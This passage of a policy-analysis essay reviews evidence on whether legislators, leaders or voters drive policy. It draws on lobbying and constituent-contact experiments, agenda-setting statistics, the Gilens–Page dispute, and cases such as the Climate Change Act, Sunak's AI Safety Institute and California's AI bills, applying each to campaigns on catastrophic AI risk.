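Where lobbying takes place may also matter. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm randomly varied whether it lobbied inside or outside the office. Camp and colleagues report that the lobbying raised public support for an education budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyists took legislative staff to dinner. The relaxed setting may have made the staff more receptive, or they may have felt they owed something in return.

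### Poll results and phone calls

Correcting politicians' mistakes about what voters want can change how those politicians vote. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They sent a random half of the legislature the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

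New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the groups were small. In one reanalysis, the effect appeared to have spread to other legislators with similar views, making the total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) withdrew this result in *Information Spillovers* after finding a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally similar in ideology. The original finding does not depend on this reanalysis.

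The New Mexico result suggests that politicians, or at least rank-and-file legislators, can learn voters' views from local polling. Nobody had to persuade them that the proposals were good or bad. But the survey asked about spending they were about to vote on, and a legislator could not tell which bill to support from a poll showing that voters fear AI.

Other experiments tested direct pressure from voters. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes one that Bergan ran with Rick Cole in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called voters, described the bill and offered to connect them directly to their state legislator. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each legislator a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls, or no calls. Those who received calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely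 to vote for the final bill.

Sixty-five calls had no more effect than 22. State legislators rarely hear from the public, so a few calls may be enough to show that voters care. The effect did not detectably vary with a legislator's party or the competitiveness of their district, though a study of a single state legislature could detect only large differences.

An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found an even larger effect from less contact. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an average of three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. An effect that large is more plausible because a New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so three emails amount to one for every thousand people.

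### Donors and senior staff

Kalla and Broockman studied who gets meetings with congressional officials. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical, asked 191 offices of House members from one party to meet local supporters. There were about a dozen supporters in each district, and all had given money to political campaigns. The group randomly described them as either constituents or donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told they would be meeting donors.

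The supporters were equally rich and equally keen in both groups, so only the information about donations can explain the difference. Offices may have hoped for money, or they may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious about the bill. Kalla and Broockman note that these were ordinary donors, and that well-known ones would presumably get a hearing even more easily.

For AI, this suggests that the super PACs opposed to regulation may be buying attention from offices that have never received their money, and that safety campaigners with donors among their supporters could get more meetings by saying so. But the experiment only measured access to meetings, so it cannot show whether donors changed anyone's vote. The experiments with lobbyists also illustrate that access is different from persuasion.

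### Experts and voters compared

| Type of contact | Effect on each legislator | Contacts needed per additional supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff briefing on four bills | 5 points more likely to cosponsor each | About 5 briefings |
| Lobbyist's briefing or research sheet | None detected | Unknown |
| 22 calls from constituents | 11–12 points more likely to vote for the bill | About 190 calls |
| Three emails from constituents | 20 points more likely to vote for the bill | About 15 emails |

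A briefing from trusted staff had a larger effect per contact than messages from voters, but a smaller effect per legislator. If each briefing covered only one bill, gaining one vote would take about 20 briefings instead of five. The estimated number of calls needed to gain one vote may also be far too high. The Michigan results do not rule out that one call has as much effect as 22, in which case calling about nine legislators once each would gain one vote.

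The outcomes are not equivalent either, because legislators vote for many more bills than they cosponsor. A 5-point increase in cosponsorship may therefore represent a bigger change of mind than a 12-point increase in votes. Neither measure shows how long the change lasted or how long the legislator spent thinking about the subject.

A fairer comparison would use the same bill and medium for both sides. Alan Yan's 2020 experiment comes closest, since it tested phone calls to state legislators from an interest group's staff and from constituents. According to Camp and colleagues' summary, the staff's calls had no effect, but there was some evidence that the constituents' calls did.

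Taken together, the experiments suggest that voters influence legislators more than lobbyists do, but they do not show that voters have more influence than experts whom legislators already trust. This puts campaigners on AI risk at a disadvantage, because most legislators would see them as lobbyists. A campaign group might have more influence by briefing a legislature's own researchers, who can then advise members, than by briefing members directly. Phone calls from its supporters also help, especially in a state where nobody else is calling about AI.

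Voters' messages are unlikely to work as well in Congress. A US House member represents about 760,000 people, so matching New Hampshire's rate of one email per thousand constituents would take about 760 emails. That is roughly ten times as many as one of ControlAI's planned appeals would produce. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that members were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013.

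*Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the result of a vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. At that rate, one of ControlAI's appeals, with 40,000 messages, would have about a 2% chance of changing a result in Congress. The calculation assumes that every message adds a little to the effect, but in Michigan the additional calls seemed to add nothing. The post describes the evidence as weak, since it comes from two experiments on one bill each.

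### National leaders and catastrophic risk

These findings are mostly about rank-and-file legislators, and hardly any of the evidence concerns elite attention. Zelizer left party leaders out of the briefing experiment because they knew its purpose. The trade association's experiment excluded chamber leaders and the holders of key committee posts. The college's lobbyist contacted all the leaders instead of choosing among them at random, which shows that a professional thought their support essential.

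Leaders might respond differently. They have more staff and hear from more lobbyists, so another briefing would add less to what they know. They also have to consider how an issue affects their whole party, and a few dozen calls from one district would be little help in judging that. But a leader who did change their mind could give a bill time on the floor, which no number of cosponsors can guarantee. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter most in drafting bills and winning over gatekeepers, but they ran their experiments after most of the drafting was done.

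The choice of bills also limits how far the results apply to AI. Zelizer chose subjects with broad support to avoid affecting controversial laws. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in that state represented veterans, and the legislature had no committee on veterans' affairs, so a one-page report could add a lot to what members knew. AI companies, by contrast, have hundreds of lobbyists trying to influence Congress. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous dispute such as Obamacare, and Bergan expects constituents' calls to matter less on polarising issues.

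In 2021, when few legislators had heard of catastrophic AI risk, the issue was probably more like the veterans' bills than it is now, after the alarm of September 2026. Many members of Congress have since taken a public position. Legislators in states with no AI laws were the most likely to open Schiff and Schiff's emails, and there are fewer of those states each year. Briefings may still work well on technical details, such as how a safety test should operate, because members can care about the danger and know very little about the remedy. The flawed veterans' bill suggests that some members would also listen to criticism of a badly drafted AI law.

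### A more decisive experiment

American state legislatures are the best place to test whether a few engaged leaders accomplish more than many concerned ordinary members, because they have 99 chambers. In a randomly chosen half of the chambers with a pending AI safety bill, nonpartisan staff could brief the presiding officer and the chair of the committee handling the bill. In the other half, they could spend the same number of hours briefing ordinary members. The main outcome would be whether the bill got a hearing and a floor vote, which, unlike cosponsorship, depend on who controls the agenda.

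Researchers could also arrange for constituents to call legislators in a random half of each group. This would test whether voter pressure makes leaders more responsive to experts, as Culpepper's theory predicts, and whether leaders notice when backbenchers support a bill. To measure attention to catastrophic risk in particular, an unrelated research team could ask members and staff about their priorities six and eighteen months later, without mentioning AI. The team could also check whether any bill that passed dealt with loss of control or mass death.

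Even an experiment of this size could detect only large effects. Suppose each group had 49 chambers, and 20% of the bills reached a floor vote in the chambers where staff briefed backbenchers. The researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if briefing leaders instead raised that figure to about 46%, but they would probably miss an increase to 30%. Members of a state's two chambers also talk to each other, so assigning whole states to each group would be safer, but that would leave only 50 units to compare.

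Campaigners might refuse to take part because some leaders would go unbriefed while a bill they cared about was pending. A waiting list, with the remaining leaders briefed in the next session, would make this easier to accept. The same design can't be used for a president or prime minister, because a country has only one at a time and there is nobody comparable to leave unbriefed.

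## Statistical studies of public opinion, political attention and policy

Researchers can also compare decades of polls, speeches, posts and laws. These comparisons cover many more issues than the field experiments do, and some include national leaders. But two trends can move together, or one can move shortly after the other, without either causing the other.

### Who raises an issue first

Monthly polls are too infrequent to show whether politicians or voters took up an issue first, because both may react to the news within days. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, got daily data from Twitter. They collected 651,116 messages that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, and millions more from four samples of American users:

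- a random 25,000 people, as the general public
- 10,000 who followed at least one of five large news outlets, as the attentive public
- 10,000 who followed three or more Republican members of Congress and no Democrats
- 10,000 who followed three or more Democratic members and no Republicans

A computer model grouped words that tended to occur together into 100 topics, and the researchers kept 46 that were political issues, such as gun violence, student debt and government surveillance. They calculated the daily share of each group's messages on each issue. They then used vector autoregression to predict each group's attention on a given day from every group's attention over the previous week. Voters count as leading Congress if their past messages improve the prediction for Congress after accounting for Congress's own past messages and the news.

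The table shows the predicted increase in Congress's attention to an issue over the 15 days after a group raised its own attention to that issue by 10 percentage points for one day.

| Group whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | About 3 points | About 3 points |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 points | 2 points |
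| The attentive public | 2.25 points | 1.75 points |
| The general public | 2 points | 1.5 points |

Influence in the other direction was weaker. When members of Congress increased their attention to an issue by the same amount, Republican supporters increased theirs by only 0.75 to 1.25 points. Barberá and colleagues conclude that legislators follow the public more than they lead it, but mainly follow their own supporters. The general public looks almost as influential as the others in the table, but it pays so little attention to politics that its attention to an issue rarely shifts by as much as 10 points.

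Barberá and colleagues acknowledge that one group moving first does not show that it caused the other to follow. If party leaders announced on Monday that the House would vote on an AI bill on Friday, supporters might tweet about the bill on Tuesday and members on Friday. The model would then show the public leading, although the leaders' schedule prompted both groups' tweets. The choice of issues may also make Congress look more responsive than it is. The topics came from legislators' tweets, so the study would miss an issue that worried voters but that no legislator mentioned. This is less of a concern because a second version of the model, built from everyone's tweets, gave similar results.

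The bigger problem for comparing elite and mass attention is that the study treats each party in Congress as a single group. Leaders are a small part of each group, so the results mostly describe rank-and-file legislators, whose tweets commit them to very little. A campaigner could reasonably infer that rank-and-file legislators will talk about catastrophic AI risk if their own party's activists do, but could not infer whether a Speaker would then schedule a bill.

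Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) studied legislative agendas in four Western democracies over almost 40 years. Changes in public priorities, measured by surveys, affected which issues legislatures attended to. Protest had no direct effect and mattered only on very specific issues, in combination with public priorities. This is discouraging for groups that hope a march about AI will get legislators' attention while most voters rank the subject low, although a protest could still affect public opinion first.

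### Presidents and the public's priorities

A head of government may be able to raise public concern about a problem simply by talking about it. Jeffrey Cohen tested this in *Presidential Rhetoric and the Public Agenda* (1995), using State of the Union addresses from 1953 to 1989. Cohen compared how much of each address dealt with the economy, foreign policy and civil rights with the share of people who named a problem in each area when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. The analysis controlled for how concerned people already were and for real conditions.

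The more a president said about an area, the more people named it. Detailed proposals added nothing to the effect of a mention, and popular presidents had no more influence on the public than unpopular ones. The effect had faded by the end of the year, except in foreign policy. Cummins describes this work as the starting point for much of the later research on presidents' influence over the agenda.

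Cohen's evidence is fairly thin, since one address a year from 1953 to 1989 gives only about 37 data points for each policy area. During that period, a few television networks reached most Americans, and people already had opinions about jobs, wars and segregation. Catastrophic AI risk was new to most voters when leaders raised it in the autumn of 2023, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for it stayed very low. Leaders may find it easier to raise public concern about a familiar problem than about a new one.

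Presidents can also influence Congress. *Popular Presidents Can Affect Congressional Attention, for a Little While* (Lovett, Bevan and Baumgartner 2015) found that legislators turned to the subjects a popular president stressed in the State of the Union. The effect was weaker under divided government and faded over time. Unpopular presidents did not have this effect. Popularity therefore seems to help presidents sway Congress, even though Cohen found that it did not help them sway the public, perhaps because legislators consider who can help them at the next election. If this holds for AI, a popular president's speech gives campaigners a few months in which a prepared bill would have a better chance. Neither study covers prime ministers, who would have much less need to persuade the legislature because their party usually controls it already.

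### Public influence on AI policy

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) applies these methods to AI. It uses 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff searched them for words associated with three frames, or ways of presenting AI: innovation and the economy, ethics and social effects, and competition with other countries.

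The next table shows how congressional tweets changed in weeks when the public tweeted one standard deviation more than usual (a common measure of how much a figure normally varies). The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject of the tweets | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Increase over the usual number | *p*-value |
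|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

A similar rise in tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. A vector autoregression, which estimated influence over the following weeks, gave similar results. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI only when the public talks about AI in general or about innovation.

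The word "only" overstates the result. The estimate for innovation is statistically significant and the one for ethics is not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the *p*-values puts that difference at 0.20 tweets a week, with a standard error of about 0.26. The public may also have influenced Congress on ethics, but by too little to detect in three years of sparse data.

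Schiff's result seems to conflict with that of Barberá and colleagues, who found little response to the general public. The most likely explanation is that many people who put #AI in their tweets work in technology or follow it closely, so they are more like an attentive public for this one subject than like the general public.

Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half during the period, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5–6% to about 8%. Coverage of ethics in the *New York Times* also grew. Legislators evidently got much of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public's tweets, and journalists, academics and campaign groups are the obvious candidates. Political attention to this aspect of AI therefore moved separately from public attention, though most of the politicians involved were not leaders.

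None of this evidence concerns catastrophe directly. Schiff's ethics category covered racial bias, transparency, human rights and safety together, and the data end about three years before ChatGPT. An increase of one or two tweets a week from a Congress of more than 500 members is also weak evidence of how members would act on a bill.

### From concern to law

In *Representation and American Governing Institutions* (2009), Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson sorted answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question and the activities of the US government into the same topics, then tested whether the two rose and fell together. The activities ranged from hearings and the introduction of bills, which are relatively easy, to laws and budgets, which need agreement from many people. Public priorities matched government activities less closely as the activities became harder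 to carry out.

This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's finding about media coverage, and suggests that mass attention alone may win a hearing but not a law. There is a less pessimistic explanation, however, which is that expensive decisions take longer. Invented figures show how a delay alone could produce the same pattern:

| Year | Share of the public naming the problem | Hearings | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
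| 1 | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6% | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4% | 2 | 1 |

Hearings rise and fall exactly with public concern, so the correlation between them is 1. Congress passes the law a year after concern peaks, so the law's correlation with concern is −0.28, even if public pressure was the only reason it passed. Researchers can look for such delays by comparing laws with concern in earlier years, but laws are rare, so they need a long record.

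AI does not have such a record. Gallup's technology category has hardly moved, so there is too little variation to correlate with policy. If salience suddenly jumped to 10% and a law followed, that would be only one case. Legislation or an accident could also settle a fast-moving issue before there were enough years of data to study it by these methods.

High public support doesn't guarantee a law. *Collective Representation in Congress* compares polling with decisions on 103 important issues between 2006 and 2022, and finds that Congress did what the majority wanted on 55% of them. The House usually passed bills in line with public support. In the Senate, passage also depended on how divided the public was and on whether one party controlled both chambers. The rules make bills hard to pass, especially unpopular ones.

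By this measure, the large majority of Americans who want independent safety standards for AI have some reason for hope in the House and less in the Senate. The 55% figure is probably too high for an issue like AI, because the 103 issues had already reached the congressional agenda. A popular proposal that a committee chair ignored would be much less likely to appear in the study, so agenda control can make a legislature look more representative than it is.

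### The dispute over Gilens and Page

People who think only elites matter often cite Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income Americans and among the affluent (those at the 90th income percentile). They also built an index of how many powerful interest groups were for or against the change. They used these measures to predict whether the government made the change within four years.

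They examined each group separately, then put all three into one regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A higher number means a stronger link with policy.

| Whose support | By itself | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support for a policy change predicted its adoption quite well, but the link almost vanished once they controlled for the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. The government adopted about 18% of changes when a fifth of affluent citizens were in favour, and about 45% when four-fifths were. Many press reports summed up the findings by calling the United States an oligarchy.

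It is hard to separate the influence of average and affluent citizens because they mostly want the same things. Gilens and Page put the correlation between their preferences at 0.78. When both groups favour a proposal and it becomes law, the result doesn't show which group the government listened to. The regression has to rely on the relatively few cases where they differ.

When two groups' preferences are highly correlated, small polling errors can greatly distort estimates of each group's influence. Suppose that average citizens and the affluent had equal influence, worth 0.20 each, and that their true preferences had a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that the polls measured the affluent perfectly, but that random error made up a fifth of the variation in the figures for average citizens. The regression would estimate the influence of average citizens at 0.09 and that of the affluent at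 0.30. It would attribute some of average citizens' influence to the affluent, because the polls of the affluent would be a more accurate measure of what both groups wanted.

Bashir (2015) argues that Gilens and Page's test tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin, and that average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent even when the two disagreed. Gilens and Page think their study is more likely to err in the other direction, by understating the influence of the very rich, because people at the 90th income percentile are only a rough stand-in for them. The polls alone cannot resolve this disagreement, since neither side has direct data on what the very rich wanted on each question.

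J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien took a simpler approach in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), counting how often majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed. The two majorities agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got the result they wanted 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With so few cases, the rich group's true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 60%, so the data are compatible with either no advantage or a meaningful one. The two groups were also only about 11 points apart, on average, on these 185 questions.

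This count also has weaknesses, since it treats a 51% majority the same as a 90% one and records a win for a group whenever the group opposes a change that fails, as most changes do. Gilens and Page's method uses more of the polling information but depends on more assumptions. It is reasonable to conclude that the affluent have at least as much influence as average citizens, and probably more, but the study does not support the claim that average citizens have none.

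Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) showed that the affluent and the middle class also tend to agree on which policies deserve more support and which deserve less. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore produce much the same laws as one that listened to the middle class. Gilens and Page take little comfort in this, because average citizens would then get what they want only by luck, and only while the affluent want the same thing. Both views can be right, since average citizens can get the policies they want without having power over them.

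For AI policy, the more basic problem is how the study defines "elite". It uses people at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $146,000 per household in 2012. About one in ten Americans was at least that well off, including many dentists, engineers and managers, and hardly any of them can schedule a bill. Most of their attention to AI would be mass attention. The study therefore compares two parts of the public, and its result would not justify spending a campaign's money on heads of government instead of voters.

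The finding on interest groups is more relevant, since technology companies lobby heavily on AI. But the index counts how many groups support each side, which makes it a poor guide when AI companies disagree among themselves. The survey questions also covered subjects that pollsters thought worth asking about in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly established disputes over taxes, welfare, wars and social policy. On a technical question that few people of any income have thought about, the public may have no settled preference for the government to follow or ignore.

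Averages over two decades can also hide how much a group's influence depends on who is in office. In *Which groups win policy under each party?*, Grossmann says Agustin Markarian and colleagues found that white voters get more of what they want under Republican control, and not only because most of them are Republicans. If influence shifts this much with an election, a fixed figure for a group's influence could mislead campaigners.

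### The advantage of committee chairs

The most direct statistical evidence on concentrated power comes from the fate of individual bills. Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman's *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014) scores members of the House from 1973 to 2008 on how far the bills they sponsored got. The score has four steps:

1. Give each bill a weight of 1 if it is commemorative (such as naming a post office), 5 if it is substantive, and 10 if it is substantive and especially significant.
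2. Add up each member's weighted bills at five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the House, and becoming law.
3. At each stage, divide the member's total by the total for all members.
4. Add the five shares, multiply by the number of members and divide by five, so that the average score is 1.

Later stages count for more because fewer bills reach them. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, a single significant bill (weight 10) would earn these shares:

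| Stage | Weighted total for all members | Share from one significant bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 5,000 | 0.0020 |
| Action in committee | 1,000 | 0.0100 |
| Action beyond committee | 800 | 0.0125 |
| Passed the chamber | 500 | 0.0200 |
| Became law | 200 | 0.0500 |

If the bill becomes law, its shares add up to 0.0945 and its sponsor scores 1.89. If it does not advance after introduction, the sponsor scores 0.04. It would take about 47 such bills to match the score from one law, so a count of AI safety bills is a poor measure of progress.

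Committee chairs score several times as high as the average member on Volden and Wiseman's measure of lawmaking effectiveness. Majority-party members also score higher than minority-party members, and the chairs' advantage remains after Volden and Wiseman control for party and seniority. These results provide evidence from actual lawmaking of power that the Shapley–Shubik index does not measure.

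Part of the advantage comes from how Congress assigns credit. Chairs usually sponsor the large recurring bills, such as the annual defence authorisation, and get credit for them whoever did the work. They can also fold a colleague's proposal into a bill of their own. The colleague then gets no credit in the original score, although Volden and Wiseman's later version counts text that becomes law inside another bill. Members who are good at passing laws may also be more likely to become chairs, so a newly promoted backbencher might not do as well as the average chair.

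The scores understate the influence of the most powerful legislators. The Speaker of the House controls the schedule but rarely sponsors bills, and so tends to score low. The scores also do not measure attention. A committee chair may pass an AI law after a week's thought, while a backbencher may spend two years on a better bill that never gets a hearing.

Still, the scores could improve on counts of members who are worried about AI. A researcher could divide the concerned members' total effectiveness score by the total for all members, which would give more weight to those who are likely to get bills passed. Scores for technology bills alone would be better, because a member who excels at passing laws for veterans may know nobody on the committee that handles AI, but they would be much less stable, since so few technology bills become law. For the Congress that meets in January 2027, old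 scores would be misleading, because the Democrats who are about to take over the committees earned theirs in the minority.

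## Cases in which leaders or the public moved policy

Statistical studies can show that attention and policy tend to move together, and a case study of a single decision can add who acted first and what each person did next. Case studies can also cover presidents and prime ministers, whom researchers cannot assign to experiments. Two cases from outside AI are useful to compare because they began within months of each other in 2005, one with a president's holiday reading and the other with a mass letter-writing campaign.

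### A president reads about 1918

In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 flu pandemic, at his ranch in Texas. Frances Townsend, his homeland security adviser, told ABC News in 2020 that Bush came back to Washington wanting a national plan while she was busy with terrorism and hurricanes. On 1 November 2005, Bush announced a National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion, including $2.8 billion for faster ways of making vaccines. Congress approved $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June, together 86% of his request.

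The usual version of this story leaves out others in Washington who had started earlier. The health department published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004. The H5N1 bird flu was killing people in South-East Asia, and in June 2005 the senators Barack Obama, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, wrote a newspaper article calling for preparations. On 29 September, a month before Bush's announcement, the Senate voted for $3.9 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. Hurricane Katrina had struck a month before that vote, and the government's poor response had made it politically dangerous to look unprepared.

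The United States would probably still have spent billions of dollars preparing for pandemic flu without the book. Bush's interest is more likely to explain the plan's breadth. By May 2006 the plan contained more than 300 tasks for departments across the government, and Congress can vote for money much more easily than it can make departments work together.

Some parts of the plan lasted longer than others. When swine flu arrived in 2009, officials sent the states 11 million courses of antiviral drugs and tens of millions of masks from the national stockpile. The government had replaced few of the masks by the time Covid arrived in 2020. BARDA, an agency Congress created in December 2006 to pay for emergency drugs and vaccines, still existed and helped fund Covid vaccines. Unlike a stockpile, which needs someone to care about it every year, an agency set up by law has its own staff to argue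 for its budget.

### Two hundred thousand letters

The Big Ask was a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth for a British law that would force the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. lgonza reports that about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and that more than 100 organisations joined a coalition behind the campaign.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2005 | Friends of the Earth launches the campaign with the singer Thom Yorke |
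| September 2006 | David Cameron, leader of the Conservative opposition, backs the call for a law |
| November 2006 | The Labour government promises a climate bill in the Queen's Speech |
| October 2008 | The House of Commons passes the bill by 463 votes to 3 |
| November 2008 | The Climate Change Act becomes law |

The campaign produced about 310 letters for each of the 646 MPs, or roughly three for every thousand people. That is three times the rate of the emails that changed votes in Bergan's New Hampshire experiment, and these letters went to a national parliament. Eventually, 412 MPs signed a motion in support.

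Those 412 MPs were almost two-thirds of the Commons, but that kind of motion has no legal force, and the bill appeared only when ministers gave it time. Cameron seems to have made a large difference, because he was using the environment to modernise his party's image and Labour did not want to look less green than the Conservatives. The letters therefore worked partly by giving the leaders of both main parties something to compete over.

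Tony Blair, the prime minister, had already made climate change a main subject of the G8 summit in July 2005, so the initiative did not come only from the public. Bryony Worthington, a Friends of the Earth campaigner, joined the civil servants who drafted the bill, so the campaign supplied expertise as well as pressure.

Britain already had a non-binding target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, and it would probably have kept setting such targets without the Big Ask campaign. The new element was a legal duty on future governments, which lgonza describes as a world first. Campaigners wanted a cut every year but got limits for five-year periods, along with a long-term target that ministers raised to 80% shortly before the bill passed.

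The UK's Climate Change Act has lasted 18 years, through several changes of prime minister and governing party. Parliament tightened its 2050 target to net zero in 2019. The Act passed with almost unanimous support but later became a party dispute. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it, the greatest threat it has faced.

### Sunak's summit and institute

Rishi Sunak's government began 2023 with no particular interest in AI catastrophe. It promised light regulation in a March policy paper, and in April it created a £100 million taskforce on large AI models, partly to build Britain's own abilities. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government mentioned existential risk in its statement afterwards. Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. He then chose Ian Hogarth, an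 investor who had publicly warned about a race to build "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce.

At Bletchley Park on 1–2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Both came a little over five months after he met the company heads.

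Specialists and executives were alarmed first, then Prime Minister Sunak, and British voters played almost no part. Sunak's attention to the issue didn't spread to voters either, judging by Trippenbach and colleagues' data on internet searches. Another prime minister would probably have kept some kind of technical taskforce, but a summit about AI catastrophe would have been much less likely, because a head of government had to invite the others and no voters or backbenchers were demanding it.

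However, Sunak did not want a law, arguing that Britain should not rush to regulate. The companies' promise to let governments test their models was voluntary, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had still not given the institute access before release. Later that year, the institute did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

Labour won the election of July 2024, eight months after the summit, and kept some of Sunak's initiatives.

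| What Sunak started or promised | What happened under Labour |
|---|---|
| The AI Safety Institute | Ministers kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security |
| International summits | They continued in Paris and Delhi, with much less about catastrophe |
| £1.3 billion for a supercomputer and other computing power | Ministers cancelled it in August 2024, then revived the supercomputer in 2025 |
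| Voluntary testing by the companies | It continued, and the law that Labour had promised did not appear |

The institute probably survived because it already had expert staff whom the new ministers found useful, and because no party had campaigned against it. It has also outlasted Labour's first change of prime minister. Sunak's attention could affect policy for only about 14 months, so hiring people quickly was probably the most lasting thing he did in that time.

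### One signature in California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on the most expensive AI models, by 29 votes to 9 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

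Support for the bill in polls depended heavily on the wording. In three polls by the AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, between 59% and 70% of Californians backed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it as creating a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and only 28% were in favour. Many respondents were probably hearing about the bill for the first time. Newsom could not run for governor again, so voters had few ways to punish him for a veto.

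Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had originally passed the Senate with two votes more than an override required, but its Assembly total was six short of the 54 needed. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years, and it did not try this time.

This is the clearest counterfactual among the AI cases, because the bill had passed the legislature and a governor who supported it would have signed it into law in 2024. The majorities may overstate how strongly legislators supported the bill, since a member who expects a veto can vote yes to please campaigners without expecting the bill to become law.

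Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, and the developer must publish it |
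| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits by the state over catastrophic harm | Yes | No, but fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |

Veto player theory predicts this kind of result. Legislators wanted more than the governor would accept, so the law ended up close to what he wanted. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, after giving SB 1047 only lukewarm support, and a bill is easier to sign when fewer groups oppose it.

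SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect politicians to neglect this kind of danger unless voters push them, but here one committed legislator and a panel of experts got a law to cover it while most voters gave AI low priority. As a compromise, the law mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. It has been in force since January 2026, and its first change of governor will come when Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

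### The White House after Mythos

In May 2026, amid alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials examine their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the models for cybersecurity risks, national security risks and other kinds of misuse.

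By August, the White House had drafted a broader framework for vetting models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came to Washington on 4 August to review it (Forlini, 2026). Taking part was voluntary, and officials had no plans to publish the framework.

Officials and company executives did all this with almost no sign of pressure from voters, hardly any of whom named technology as the country's most important problem. The administration opposed AI regulation in general, so officials worried about hacking had apparently found a form of oversight the president would tolerate.

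Some of it would probably have happened without Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to similar testing in August 2024, under President Biden, and other companies might have joined them eventually. Mythos more likely affected how quickly it happened and how senior the people involved were.

The arrangement did not legally require companies to take part, so a company could withdraw from it or release a model after a bad result. Because the framework is secret, voters and most legislators cannot check whether it covers a system that escapes human control through its own behaviour. The risks on the May list mostly concern what people might do with AI.

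Still, informal oversight can become a model for legislation. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a Senate bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalize what the administration was already doing.

### The alarm of September 2026

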